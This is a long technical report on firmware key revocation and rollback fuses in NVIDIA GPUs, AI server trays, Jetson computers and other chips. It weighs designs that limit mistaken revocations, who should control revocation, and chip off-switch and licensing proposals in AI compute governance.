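Nova, a Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, has to choose one of those signatures before the GPU will run FWSEC with full privileges. The code is by the kernel developer Alexandre Courbot, in */linux/drivers/gpu/nova-core/firmware/fwsec.rs*, and works as follows:

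1. The driver reads a version number from the GPU's fuses. In the Linux kernel's *ga102.rs*, each of three processors on the GPU has 16 such numbers, one per firmware program. The driver takes the position of the highest burned bit, so 0111 means 3.
2. It looks in the image's header for a signature made for that number.
3. If it finds one, it inserts the signature into the image. Otherwise, it reports "no matching signature" and gives up.

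The driver's check differs from the rollback floor in the boot rule. It requires the image to have a signature for the exact number in the fuses, so a newer image can fail as well as an older one.

| Number in the fuses | Image signed for 1, 2 and 3 | Image signed only for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Signature found | No matching signature |
| 3 | Signature found | No matching signature |
| 4 | No matching signature | Signature found |

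Before raising the number on a card from 3 to 4, NVIDIA would have to install an image with signatures for both numbers. Otherwise the driver could not start the GPU until someone wrote new firmware to the card.

The fuses can make old firmware unusable, but this isn't key revocation, because the same key could have made all the signatures. The driver code only reads the fuses, so it doesn't show who can burn them or whether the number ever changes after the card leaves the factory.

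According to NVIDIA's *Bootloader Ratcheting*, the company can respond to a serious flaw by raising the factory-burned part of the floor on its vehicle computers, but only while they are still on the production line. If NVIDIA treats its GPUs the same way, the number would never rise on a card already sold. Cards made at different times would have different numbers, which would explain why one image carries several signatures.

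The code is also only indirect evidence about AI chips. Courbot's list of supported chips, in */linux/drivers/gpu/nova-core/falcon/hal.rs*, has five Ampere models, GA102 to GA107. It includes neither the A100, the main AI chip of that generation, nor the H100. Nova also doesn't run this FWSEC stage on Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, so the same signature choice may not apply there.

### Revocation fuses beside the GPU

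The clearest evidence of key revocation in an AI server comes from its switch trays, which carry data between GPUs. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* covers the external root-of-trust chips on these trays. Each chip protects a single NVSwitch (which routes the data), management controller, processor or FPGA (a reprogrammable chip).

The root-of-trust chip reports measurements of itself and of the component. Remote software uses them for attestation, in which a device gives signed proof of its state and the software compares it with values the manufacturer has published. The measurements include:

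- hashes of the anti-rollback fuses and the key revocation fuses for the root-of-trust chip's own firmware
- hashes of the anti-rollback fuses and the key revocation fuses for the component's firmware
- the security version of the component firmware in each of its two boot slots
- a "revocation mode", which NVIDIA lists without explanation.

These parts therefore have a mechanism that could brick them, though the list doesn't show that NVIDIA has ever used it to revoke a key. The list does not include the GPU. But if every NVSwitch in a rack rejected its firmware, the GPUs would probably start yet be of little use for training a large model, which requires them to exchange data constantly.

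The compute trays, which hold the GPUs, may have similar fuses. The switch-tray list applies to root-of-trust firmware from version 01.04.0009. NVIDIA's release notes for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, list root-of-trust firmware 01.04.0031 for the compute trays. The similar version numbers suggest that both types of tray run the same line of firmware, but they don't prove that the chips have the same fuses or use them in the same way.

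Switch trays also have a defence against the mismatch that bricked some Pixel 6 phones. After a new version starts successfully, a background process copies it into the other slot, which may take a few minutes. Automatic copying may not always be on. A sample report in NVIDIA's user manual for the switch's management controller shows it turned off, with the copy "Pending". If the floor rose while a component was in that state, its second slot could become useless.

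The same sample lists an action called "SetIrreversibleConfig" and shows the corresponding setting as disabled. The name suggests a safeguard that requires an administrator to enable the setting before the chip will make a permanent change, but the sample doesn't define the action. An intruder with administrator access might also be able to enable the setting.

### Downgrades that NVIDIA does not support

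NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use Secure AI with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later that downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported", but gives no reason. Secure AI is NVIDIA's name for features that include confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. HGX is the board on which NVIDIA supplies a set of GPUs, usually eight, to server makers.

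The warning more likely reflects a compatibility requirement than a higher minimum version set in fuses, although NVIDIA has not confirmed this. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) made version 1.8.0 the minimum for confidential computing on the H100 and H200, so a customer who went below it would lose support regardless of any fuse. The warning also applies only to Secure AI, whereas a minimum set in fuses would normally apply to the board however it was used.

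The ConnectX-8 network adapter's downgrade limit, at version 40.45.1020, is harder to interpret. NVIDIA gives no reason for it, and NVIDIA's network devices have at least two mechanisms that could enforce such a limit.

One revocation mechanism uses fuses. NVIDIA's documentation for its firmware tools describes a query that returns the device's "EFUSE security version", the "Image security version" of the firmware in flash, and a "programming method" that indicates when the device will burn its fuses to match the image. The other mechanism uses data in the firmware file. NVIDIA's tools can write a "forbidden versions" section into an image, and this kind of list doesn't require burning a fuse.

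An adapter's owner could test the first explanation by running the query before and after an update to 40.45.1020. If the fused number rose, the device had burned in a new minimum. If it stayed the same, the limit would have to come from a forbidden list, a fuse burned earlier or NVIDIA's support policy.

Operators can return at least some components of some NVIDIA AI servers to older firmware. The *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* and the *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, which cover complete servers that NVIDIA sells under its own name, both include a procedure called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade". A forced installation may skip a version check in the update software, but it cannot lower a minimum version burned into fuses. The guides are therefore consistent both with servers that have no such fuses and with servers whose fuses NVIDIA seldom burns.

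### The HBM3 memory repair

NVIDIA burns fuses on some Hopper GPUs to repair faults that appear in their HBM3, the fast memory packaged with the GPU and connected to it through several channels. According to an NVIDIA security advisory, burning the fuses permanently disables a faulty channel. The repair takes place during the diagnostic tests that precede a return to the manufacturer, and the GPU can then stay in normal use instead of being returned.

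The repair had an unplanned effect on customers who use attestation:

1. The fuse burn disabled the faulty channel and changed one of the GPU's measurements.
2. Software checking the GPU compared its measurements with the expected values.
3. Drivers older than 550.127.05 did not recognise the repaired configuration as legitimate.
4. The check reported a mismatch, and attestation failed.

The advisory lists five affected driver releases, from 550.54.14 to 550.113. NVIDIA told customers that the failures were not a security vulnerability and recommended a newer driver. It also suggested that they show the advisory to their security teams, since a failed attestation looks the same whether a repair or an attack caused it. The advisory doesn't give the number of GPUs affected.

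No hardware was permanently disabled, but a failed check can keep a working GPU idle. According to NVIDIA's release notes, when confidential computing is fully on, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready. A user could override the result, but would then be trusting a GPU that had just failed its security check.

The permanent change worked as NVIDIA's engineers intended. The problem arose because other software had not been prepared for it. Raising the rollback floor on a switch tray could cause the same problem, because the tray's expected measurements include hashes of the fuses. An operator who compared the tray with outdated values would see a mismatch even if the new floor were correct.

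The advisory also shows that some fuses on a Hopper GPU can still be burned after the GPU is in service. It doesn't link these fuses to the FSP's firmware checks, and a tool that can disable a memory channel may be unable to affect keys.

### Revoking certificates online

NVIDIA can withdraw trust from a GPU by revoking a certificate, without blowing any fuses on the chip. Each H100 has an identity key in its fuses, and a chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the chain, including one for the individual device and one for the model. During attestation, the verification software uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any of them has been revoked.

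If NVIDIA revoked a device's certificate, that GPU would fail attestation. Revoking the certificate for a GPU model would presumably make every GPU of that model fail attestation, even though all of them could still start. Customers who don't use attestation would notice nothing, but those who require it for every job could lose access to a large fleet at once.

This kind of revocation is much easier to undo than a burned fuse. The common standard for certificates lets an issuer place a certificate on hold and later release it. NVIDIA appears to use holds for some of its published reference values, because its compatibility matrix refers to a "CERTHOLD" status. A hold on the values for a flawed firmware version could discourage its use much as a rollback floor would, without the risk of bricking hardware.

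Operators depend on NVIDIA for this service. For the external root-of-trust chips, NVIDIA (2025) specifies that all attestation certificates lead back to its own root certificate and that it does not support alternatives.

### How updates reach the servers

In the procedures NVIDIA publishes for its DGX servers, the operator installs the firmware. For an H100 or H200 server, the operator:

1. downloads a package from NVIDIA's support portal
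2. gives NVIDIA's update tool the network address, username and password of the server's management controller, as in NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*
3. compares the installed versions with those in the package
4. starts the installation.

According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, the operator can also send the update through the management controller's standard remote interface, and can update several servers together by listing them in one file. For newer GB200 racks, operators can use either the same tool or Mission Control, NVIDIA's software for running a data centre (NVIDIA, 2025). Other server makers add a step. Dell, for example, repackages the firmware for the H100 board and installs it through its own management controller (Dell, *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail*).

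None of these procedures lets NVIDIA push firmware to a server on its own initiative, though another channel could exist. With these procedures, operators can try a package on a few machines first. They have less control over the firmware that comes with the GPU driver, because installing a new driver also installs that firmware.

NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* describes a single file for the GPU trays of both models. It includes firmware for the GPUs, the NVSwitches, the root-of-trust chips and the tray's management controller. A serious error in such a file could therefore affect all eight GPUs in a server and the chips meant to protect them.

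NVIDIA says one GPU tray takes about 11 minutes to update when its parts update in parallel. An operator with 100 servers, or 800 GPUs, would need almost 19 hours to update them one after another, which leaves time to notice a tray that doesn't come back online. An intruder would have good reason to update all the servers at once, which could take less than half an hour.

Signature checks still limit what an intruder can do after taking over the management controllers. According to NVIDIA's *mstflint*, network adapters from the ConnectX-4 onwards can verify new firmware whether it comes from the server, the network or the management controller. Confidential computing would not help the owner keep the GPUs running. Gu and colleagues note that it protects the secrecy and integrity of data but not availability, so someone who controls the server can deny service at will.

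The main processor in a DGX server also uses UEFI Secure Boot, so it has the revocation lists described earlier for PCs. The July 2026 release added Microsoft's 2023 key exchange key, authorized by NVIDIA's platform key. Microsoft can therefore sign changes to the lists on these servers too, and a mistaken change could keep a server from booting even if its GPUs work.

### What NVIDIA has not made public

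NVIDIA describes its GPUs' security only in general terms, and most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues had to infer much of the H100's design from driver code, patents and intercepted messages. They could not establish which of two processors on the GPU performs attestation, because NVIDIA named one in a conference talk and the other in its patents.

The sources discussed above leave these questions about Hopper and Blackwell GPUs unanswered:

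- Does the GPU accept more than one signing key, and can it revoke any of them?
- Can its minimum firmware version rise after sale, and what would trigger the change?
- If the GPU rejects its stored firmware, can the external root-of-trust chip or the management controller install a replacement?
- How many people at NVIDIA must approve a release that burns fuses?

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs may have revocation fuses despite the lack of documentation. NVIDIA explains key revocation in detail for its Jetson computers, where customers choose the keys and need to know how to retire them. It signs the firmware for its data-centre GPUs itself, so it has less need to explain the process to others.

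NVIDIA's design also doesn't show whether signing keys can be revoked after sale on AI accelerators from AMD, Google or Huawei. AMD's Versal chips have documented key slots, but they are a separate product line from its AI GPUs. The question remains open here for all three companies' accelerators, which doesn't mean that revocation is impossible on them.

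## Designs that limit the damage of a wrong revocation

NVIDIA has not explained how revocation works on its data-centre GPUs, but its instructions for the Jetson Thor describe several ways to keep a mistaken revocation from bricking a computer. Other designs let a device try new firmware before it loses the ability to run the old version. Operators can also limit the damage by updating a few devices first and keeping a way to repair them.

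### How the Jetson Thor restricts revocation

A Jetson Thor accepts 16 keys, numbered 0 to 15, and nobody can revoke key 15. To revoke others, the signer lists them in a bitmap, a number in which each binary digit stands for one key. In NVIDIA's example, the signer wants to revoke keys 0, 1 and 5:

2⁰ + 2¹ + 2⁵ = 1 + 2 + 32 = 35

In binary, 35 is 100011, which has ones in positions 0, 1 and 5 counting from the right. NVIDIA writes it in hexadecimal, as 0x23.

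The signer also sets an "active index", the number of the key that the new firmware uses. If the signer has switched on the chip's revocation policy, a fuse setting, the chip revokes a listed key only if the key's number is lower than the active index. NVIDIA therefore tells the signer to use an index of at least 6 in this example.

| Key in the bitmap | Active index 6 | Active index 2 |
|---|---|---|
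| 0 | Revoked | Revoked |
| 1 | Revoked | Revoked |
| 5 | Revoked | Still accepted, because 5 is not lower than 2 |

The rule protects the key in use. Even if the signer mistakenly listed all 16 keys, firmware with an active index of 6 could not revoke keys 6 to 15.

It can also hide a mistake. With an index of 2, the computer starts normally, and the signer may believe that it has shut out a thief who holds key 5. NVIDIA's last step is to check that the computer boots, which would not reveal the problem. A better test would be to confirm that a spare computer rejects firmware signed with key 5.

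A further rule covers the second boot slot, which NVIDIA calls the inactive boot chain. The Thor does not revoke a key that this slot still uses, so the signer has to update both slots first. Flashing the computer over a cable updates both at once. An over-the-air update changes only one, so the signer has to send it twice. Suppose both slots start with firmware signed with key 0, and the new firmware uses key 6:

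| Stage | Slot A | Slot B | Key 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | Key 0, running | Key 0 | Accepted |
| After the first update | Key 0 | Key 6, running | Accepted, because slot A needs it |
| After the second update | Key 6, running | Key 6 | Revoked during this start |

Leaving the revocation to a second update would prevent it from making the fallback slot useless, as raising the minimum allowed version did on the Pixel 6. But a computer will continue to accept the stolen key until it gets the second update, and an attacker who can block that update can keep it that way. The signer therefore has to track how many computers have installed both updates.

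These rules protect better against mistakes than against a thief. MB2, the program that carries out the revocation, is part of the signed boot firmware, so a thief with an accepted key could sign an altered version that skips any check MB2 makes itself. NVIDIA doesn't say which checks are in hardware, where the thief could not remove them.

### A last key that nobody can revoke

The older Jetson Orin computers accept three keys, and the signer can revoke the first two. The signer has to sign the new firmware with the second or third key to revoke the first, and with the third to revoke the second. NVIDIA's *Revoke a Fused PKC Key* describes the same three-key arrangement on the company's IGX computers, which can always boot firmware signed with the last key.

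The Orin and Thor differ mainly in how soon the signer runs out of spare keys. On an Orin, two revocations leave only the last key. A Thor allows many more, but NVIDIA's instructions are unclear about the exact number. They describe key 14 as revocable, which would require an active index of 15, but the worked example limits the index to 14. A cautious signer should plan for 14 revocations.

The unrevocable key ensures that *K* \ *R* in the boot rule is never empty, so revocation alone cannot permanently brick a device while the signer holds the private half of that key. AMD's Versal chips have no such protection.

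The weakness is that the signer has no remedy in the chip if a thief gets the last key. Raising the rollback floor doesn't help, because the thief can sign malicious firmware with any version number for as long as the hardware exists. The owner can still disconnect or replace the devices. The signer could also lose its only copy of the key. Keeping more copies reduces that risk but makes theft more likely.

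For most fleets, the unrevocable key still seems the better choice, provided the signer keeps it offline and saves it for emergencies. A key that signs routine releases is exposed far more often. Keeping the unrevocable key in reserve is easier on a Thor, where the signer has many other keys to use first. On an Orin, once the signer has revoked two keys, the last one has to sign every later release, so it is in regular use when its theft would do the most harm.

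Some owners, such as companies that use the chips to control dangerous machinery, might prefer a design that lets them revoke everything, because they would rather have a dead device than one under a thief's control.

The last key also doesn't stop someone from raising the rollback floor too far. CHIPS Alliance lists a separate Caliptra fuse field that sets the maximum allowed version for the signed manifest covering a chip's other firmware. Suppose the maximum is 20 and someone types 128 instead of 12. If the chip enforces the maximum before it burns any fuses, it will reject the manifest and leave the counter unchanged. The limit would also restrict a thief who tried to use up the counter on purpose.

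### Trying new firmware before giving up the old

With delayed commitment, a device runs new firmware for a while before it permanently blocks the old version. Digi, which makes computer modules for industrial products, splits key revocation into two steps. The owner first installs boot firmware signed with a different key and restarts the device. Digi says the process is still reversible at this point. The owner then runs a separate command that burns the revocation fuse.

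AMD uses delayed commitment for the firmware behind SEV-SNP, a feature of its server processors that protects a customer's virtual machine from the company running the server. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the firmware tracks both the version that is running and the version that the operator has committed to. AMD's example works as follows:

1. The server starts with version 1.51.1, the committed version.
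2. The hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines, provisionally installs version 1.51.21.
3. If the new version causes trouble, the hypervisor can reinstall 1.51.1. It cannot install anything else during the trial.
4. If the new version works, the hypervisor sends a command called SNP_COMMIT, and the processor will no longer go back to 1.51.1.

The hypervisor can usually do this while virtual machines are running. KVM Forum's *Supporting SEV firmware hotload in KVM* (2025), a conference talk summary, says cloud providers want this so they can fix security problems with less disruption.

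If the new firmware detects during the trial that it cannot run safely, it tries to restore the committed version automatically. If that fails, AMD recommends rebooting the server. Some older firmware cannot restore itself, so an administrator has to load the committed version by hand. Andersen (2026), in *crypto/ccp*, proposed Linux code that installs firmware provisionally and leaves the commit to the operator. His code doesn't keep a copy of the old firmware, so an administrator who hasn't saved one may be unable to restore it.

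Customers can see whether the operator has committed to the new firmware. During the trial, the processor's attestation reports never show a higher security version than the committed one, even though newer firmware is running. This is sensible because the operator could return to the old firmware at any time. But a customer who insists on the latest fix may refuse to use the server until the trial ends.

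AMD's specification does not say whether a commit burns a fuse, so it is better evidence for the procedure than for its use with fuses. Trusted Firmware-A, open-source boot software for Arm processors, applies the same procedure to a device's permanent version counter. According to its documentation, *Firmware Update (FWU)*, new firmware first starts in a trial state. The boot software raises the counter only after a program in the running system has made further checks and marked the update as accepted.

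### How long old flaws stay usable

During the trial, an attacker can still return the device to the old firmware and exploit its flaws. AMD's specification sets no deadline for the commit, so the old version stays usable indefinitely on a server whose operator never commits.

Arm's design adds a further wait. Arm's *FWU AntiRollbackVersion* (2021) shows that the boot software raises the counter at the next restart after the device has accepted the update. From the day the signer releases a fix, the old flaw therefore stays usable for:

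time to install + length of the trial + wait for the next restart

If an operator takes 7 days to install the fix, tries it for 14 days, and restarts the server 30 days after that, the old flaw stays usable for 51 days. With AMD's commit command, which doesn't wait for a restart, it would stay usable for 21 days.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a serious flaw in SEV firmware that could have let someone with physical access to a server run their own code on its security processor. AMD considered the attack outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent, but released mitigations for several lines of server processors on 2 December 2025. If an operator installs a fix for such a flaw but doesn't commit it, anyone who controls the hypervisor can bring the flaw back.

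An automatic deadline would limit the exposure, but it could also lock in faulty firmware on a server that nobody had checked. Alerting the operator when a trial runs too long would be safer. Arm's *Programming model*, which covers a related update interface, specifies that a device does not preserve the trial state through a reboot. This at least prevents a trial from continuing unnoticed for months.

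### Sending an update to a small group first

Delayed commitment protects each device separately, while a trial group protects the rest of the fleet by exposing only a few devices to an irreversible change.

Suppose a faulty revocation disables 1% of the devices that receive it, and the operator first sends it to 300. The chance that at least one of them fails is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The trial detects the fault about 95% of the time and disables 3 devices on average. Sending the same revocation to 100,000 devices at once would disable about 1,000.

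The operator will still miss the fault in about 5% of cases and send the revocation to the other 99,700 devices, where it will disable about 997. Including that risk, the expected loss is about 52 devices:

3 + 0.049 × 997 ≈ 52

Adding a second group of 3,000 before the full release reduces the expected loss to between 4 and 5, because a 1% fault is almost certain to appear in a group that large.

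Detecting rarer faults requires larger groups. By a common rule of thumb, a group of about 3 ÷ *p* devices has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects a share *p* of the fleet.

| Share of devices the fault disables | Chance that 300 devices reveal it | Group needed for a 95% chance | Loss if 100,000 devices get it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 | 100 |
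| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 | 10 |

The calculation assumes that the trial group is representative and that devices fail independently. Real faults often affect one model or one firmware version. If the 1% that will fail are all older boards and the trial group contains only new ones, the fault will not appear in the trial, however large the group is. If every older board fails, including just one in the group is enough to reveal the fault. Operators should therefore include each kind of device, as Microsoft recommends for its Secure Boot changes, and several of each, because a fault may appear only intermittently, as the HP Sure Start fault did.

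Parts that share an update can also fail together. NVIDIA supplies one firmware file for a tray of eight GPUs, so a trial on 304 GPUs may provide only 38 independent tests, one per tray. If a fault disables 1% of trays, the trial has about a 32% chance of finding it (1 − 0.99³⁸).

Some failures stay hidden at first, as on the Pixel 6, so a trial of a new rollback floor should also include a full power-off, a start from each boot slot, and an attempt to use the recovery tools.

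A trial can't detect malicious firmware that behaves normally until after the trial ends. Such firmware would cause no failures during a two-week trial, whether the group has 300 devices or 30,000. An attacker who controls the release process could also send the trial group a harmless file and everyone else a malicious one.

An operator can prevent an attacker from switching the file after the trial by checking that the wider fleet gets exactly the file that passed. To limit the damage from a delayed attack, it can keep part of the fleet on the previous release for longer. If 20% of devices update 30 days after the others and the attack starts on day 10, that 20% will keep working, though their old flaws will stay unfixed for an extra 30 days.

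### Stops that someone can undo

A signer can sometimes block a key or a program without burning a fuse. The decision is then reversible, but each method gives up some security.

The simplest design keeps the revocation list in rewritable memory. Microchip's *Revocation Table* warns that someone who changes the table without permission could invalidate good keys or remove revocations. For its dsPIC33A chips, Microchip therefore describes an area of flash that software can write but not erase. This stops an intruder from removing a revocation, but it also makes a mistaken revocation permanent, as a fuse would.

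The fixed key in a chip can also authorise other keys. On an Android phone, the main signed record can authorise another organisation's key for one part of the software. According to the Android Open Source Project, the signer can withdraw that authority by updating the record. A later update could restore it.

This method still needs a rollback floor, because an attacker might reinstall the earlier record to restore a withdrawn key. The floor cannot be lowered, but it blocks only old records, so the signer can still reverse its decision by issuing a new record that names the same key.

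NVIDIA's *Security Keys List* describes a similar option for Jetson computers, in which a separate company signs the UEFI firmware with its own key and the public half is built into MB2. Replacing the company's key should require only a new MB2, signed with a key that the fuses accept, so the owner can save the spare keys in the fuses for a more serious theft.

With an expiring authorisation, a device runs only while it holds an unexpired signed permit, and the signer stops it by declining to renew the permit. If each permit lasts 30 days and devices renew every 10 days, a device always has between 20 and 30 days left. If the renewal service breaks down, its operator has at least 20 days to repair it before any device stops. But the signer may have to wait up to 30 days to stop a stolen device.

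Longer permits let devices keep running through longer outages of the renewal service, but they also make a deliberate shutdown slower. Each device also needs a clock that an intruder can't set back. An attacker who keeps the renewal service offline for long enough can stop every device without signing anything. Renewing the permits gets devices working again if they can still receive them.

| Method | How to undo a mistake | What it gives up |
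|---|---|---|
| Fuse revocation | Impossible | The ability to correct a mistake |
| Rewritable revocation list | Restore the list | An intruder who can write to the memory can undo a real revocation |
| Replaceable key under a fixed one | Issue a new signed record | It fails if a thief has the fixed key |
| Certificate hold, as on NVIDIA's attestation service | Release the hold | It has no effect on anyone who doesn't check |
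| Expiring authorisation | Renew it | The stop takes time, and every device depends on renewal |

A signer could use two of these in order. When it suspects that a key has been stolen, it would first add the key to a rewritable list, which takes effect quickly and can be reversed if the suspicion is wrong. After confirming the theft and updating every boot slot, it would burn the fuse. An intruder with deep access to a device could defeat the list, but would benefit only until the fuse was burned.

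### Recovery ports and spare parts

A device that cannot start can still receive firmware through a recovery port. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists "OCP Recovery / Streaming Boot" among Caliptra's features. OCP is the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs for data centres. Its recovery standard lets another chip on the board, such as the management controller, send firmware to a device whose own copy is unusable, so staff don't have to visit each server with a cable.

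CHIPS Alliance treats the recovery interface as a route that an attacker might control, so Caliptra applies its usual signature and version checks to firmware that arrives through it. The interface can therefore help only with a recoverable brick.

These checks make a recovery port safer to keep. Disabling the port stops someone from using it to install a genuine but flawed image or to wipe the device, but a rollback floor already removes much of the risk from flawed images. For a large fleet, it is usually better to leave the port working and restrict who can reach it. The operator should also store signed images somewhere that stays available if the fleet fails.

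If a permanently bricked chip is soldered to its board, the owner may have to replace the whole board. As a rough guide, in a trial of 300 devices with a 1% failure rate, six spares would cover the losses about 97% of the time. After a release to all 100,000 devices, the owner would need about 1,000 spares at the same failure rate.

Spares only help if they have not received the faulty revocation. An operator should keep some switched off, or at least outside the automatic update system, and install a known good release before connecting them. Otherwise, a spare could download the faulty revocation and fail too. A spare stored for two years will have an old rollback floor and accept keys that the signer has since revoked, so it needs the safe updates before it goes into service.

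## Who should hold the power to revoke keys on AI chips

A wrong revocation disables a fleet only if somebody approves it, it reaches devices that are not ready, and nobody revives them. Different people can control each stage, so the question of who should hold the power to revoke is really about three powers:

- authorising a revocation, by signing an instruction that the chip will obey
- triggering it on a device, by delivering the instruction and letting the fuse burn
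- reviving the device, by signing firmware that it will still accept.

Phones, PCs and servers divide these powers differently.

| Device | Who authorises | Who triggers | Who can revive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | The phone maker | The maker's update, once the owner installs it | The phone maker |
| Windows PC | Microsoft | Windows, or a company's administrator | Usually the owner, by turning off Secure Boot |
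| Jetson computer | The company that chose the keys | The same company, or its customer | The same company |
| NVIDIA AI server | NVIDIA | The operator who installs the firmware | NVIDIA |

The last row is an inference from NVIDIA's published update procedures, but some evidence suggests that a revocation could stop an H100. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, quotes NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the chip. According to the brief, a device called the CEC implements "rollback protection and key revocation" and checks the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU boot. A revocation in the CEC could stop the card even if the GPU has no revocation fuses of its own. It is unclear from the quoted passage how many keys the CEC accepts or who can revoke them.

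The power to sign a revocation instruction and the power to deliver it do little harm when held separately. An intruder in a server's management controller can deliver an instruction but not sign one, and a signer cannot burn fuses in a machine whose owner declines the update. The power to sign rescue firmware is dangerous by itself, because anyone who has it can also sign malicious firmware. Someone who holds all three powers can disable a fleet and then demand money or a political concession to restore it.

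### When a revocation can serve as an off-switch

A security revocation invalidates a key, and if it goes well, every owner's chip keeps running on firmware signed with another key. An off-switch is meant to stop the chip itself.

A signer could use the same fuse to disable a chip permanently, by revoking every key it accepts, or temporarily, by revoking only the key in use and withholding the replacement firmware. If the signer gave that firmware to some customers but not others, the excluded customers' chips would stay disabled until the signer relented. Making the last key impossible to revoke would not prevent this withholding, because only the signer can use that key.

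Revocation is a poor way to shut down chips whose owner won't cooperate. The chip checks its firmware at startup, so a running chip keeps working until it restarts. An owner who expects a revocation can also stop installing updates, which keeps the instruction from reaching the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, makes the general point that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places. A revocation would therefore work better against customers who trust their supplier than against smugglers.

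### Chips that stop unless someone renews their permission

Petrie's proposals avoid the delivery problem by relying on expiring authorisations, which stop a chip unless someone renews them.

His 2024 design, which he calls Offline Licensing, builds on earlier work by Aarne, Kulp and their colleagues. A regulator signs a small file, the licence, that lets one chip run for a set number of clock cycles. After secure boot, the chip does the following:

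1. It looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any licence already used, and carries the regulator's signature.
3. It records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It runs the meter down as it works. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. The regulator can disable the chip by not issuing another licence.

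The record of used licences has to survive tampering, so Petrie suggests keeping it in spare fuses. He thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. At one bit a week, 100 bits would last less than two years. Each licence would therefore have to cover a longer period, so the regulator would wait longer for a chip to stop.

The regulator's control under this design depends on the chip maker, because the chip reads the regulator's public key from firmware that the maker signs. The maker, or anyone who stole its signing key, could release firmware with a different regulator's key or with no licence check at all. Owners could also go back to older, unlicensed firmware unless the rollback floor rose first. Petrie suggests that a government might compel the update for chips already sold. That would mean raising the floor on a whole fleet by law, with the same risks that phone makers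 took when they raised theirs.

The 2025 design enforces licences in circuitry rather than firmware. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits, each controlling an essential function such as routing data. A circuit starts with an allowance of zero, generates a random number, and does its job only after it receives a licence signed for that number. The public key is wired into the circuit. Petrie estimates that each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use roughly 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip.

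Fixed wiring stops the maker from swapping the key later, but also prevents anyone from replacing a key that a thief has copied. Petrie would limit the damage by giving different batches of chips different keys. If someone destroyed every copy of a key, the chips that depended on it would stop permanently, so he recommends encrypted backups in several places. He also proposes licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection.

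If nobody can reach the revocation authority, the chips keep running, including any that accept a stolen key, whereas a licensed fleet eventually stops if nobody can reach the licensing authority.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues warned that remote enforcement can itself create security risks. Petrie (2025) partly accepts this point and requires that nobody be able to use the security circuits to block legitimate owners. He proposes protecting the keys with backups, secure hardware and shared custody, so the fleet's safety would depend on how well an institution guards its keys for years.

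### What NVIDIA and China have said

NVIDIA rejects off-switches altogether. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that NVIDIA GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He called a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He did not object to software for monitoring and patching "with the user's knowledge and consent".

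A revocation fuse is hardwired and permanent, so a useful test is whether the owner knows about each burn and agrees to it. OnePlus owners reported a failure of this test, in which a routine update burned the fuse without telling them. NVIDIA has published so little about the fuses in its data-centre GPUs that customers can't easily apply the test to them.

NVIDIA later went further, saying in a statement quoted by Mujtaba in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* that no feature in its GPUs lets NVIDIA "or a remote actor" disable them. This is plausible if it means NVIDIA can't disable a GPU by itself, since its published procedures leave operators to install its releases. But the statement doesn't rule out a signed release that an operator installs in good faith and that then stops the GPU from working.

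The Chinese government had raised the matter first. In late July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA and demanded documents about alleged vulnerabilities in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Rejects Kill Switch and Backdoor Mandates for AI Chips*. Kicevski (2025), in *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs*, writes that the question was whether the chip had hidden access points. Neither account offers evidence that it did. But a foreign buyer has little way to check a denial when most of the firmware is closed, so the suspicion can last even if it is unjustified.

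The dispute also covers software that reports where chips are. In 2025, NVIDIA presented its monitoring service as optional software that customers install themselves. It said the software provides read-only data and cannot change how a GPU is configured or works. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs.

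A read-only tool cannot revoke a key by burning a fuse. But the change shows how little a customer's consent can mean when one supplier dominates the market. A neocloud that refuses the software may lose access to the chips, and a supplier could require a key-revoking firmware update on the same terms.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have mostly pursued chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification on advanced chips before export. Its first version would also have ordered a study of further measures, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips (AGORA, *Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025). Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* took this to mean degraded performance or a kill switch, which is a fair reading of such broad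 wording.

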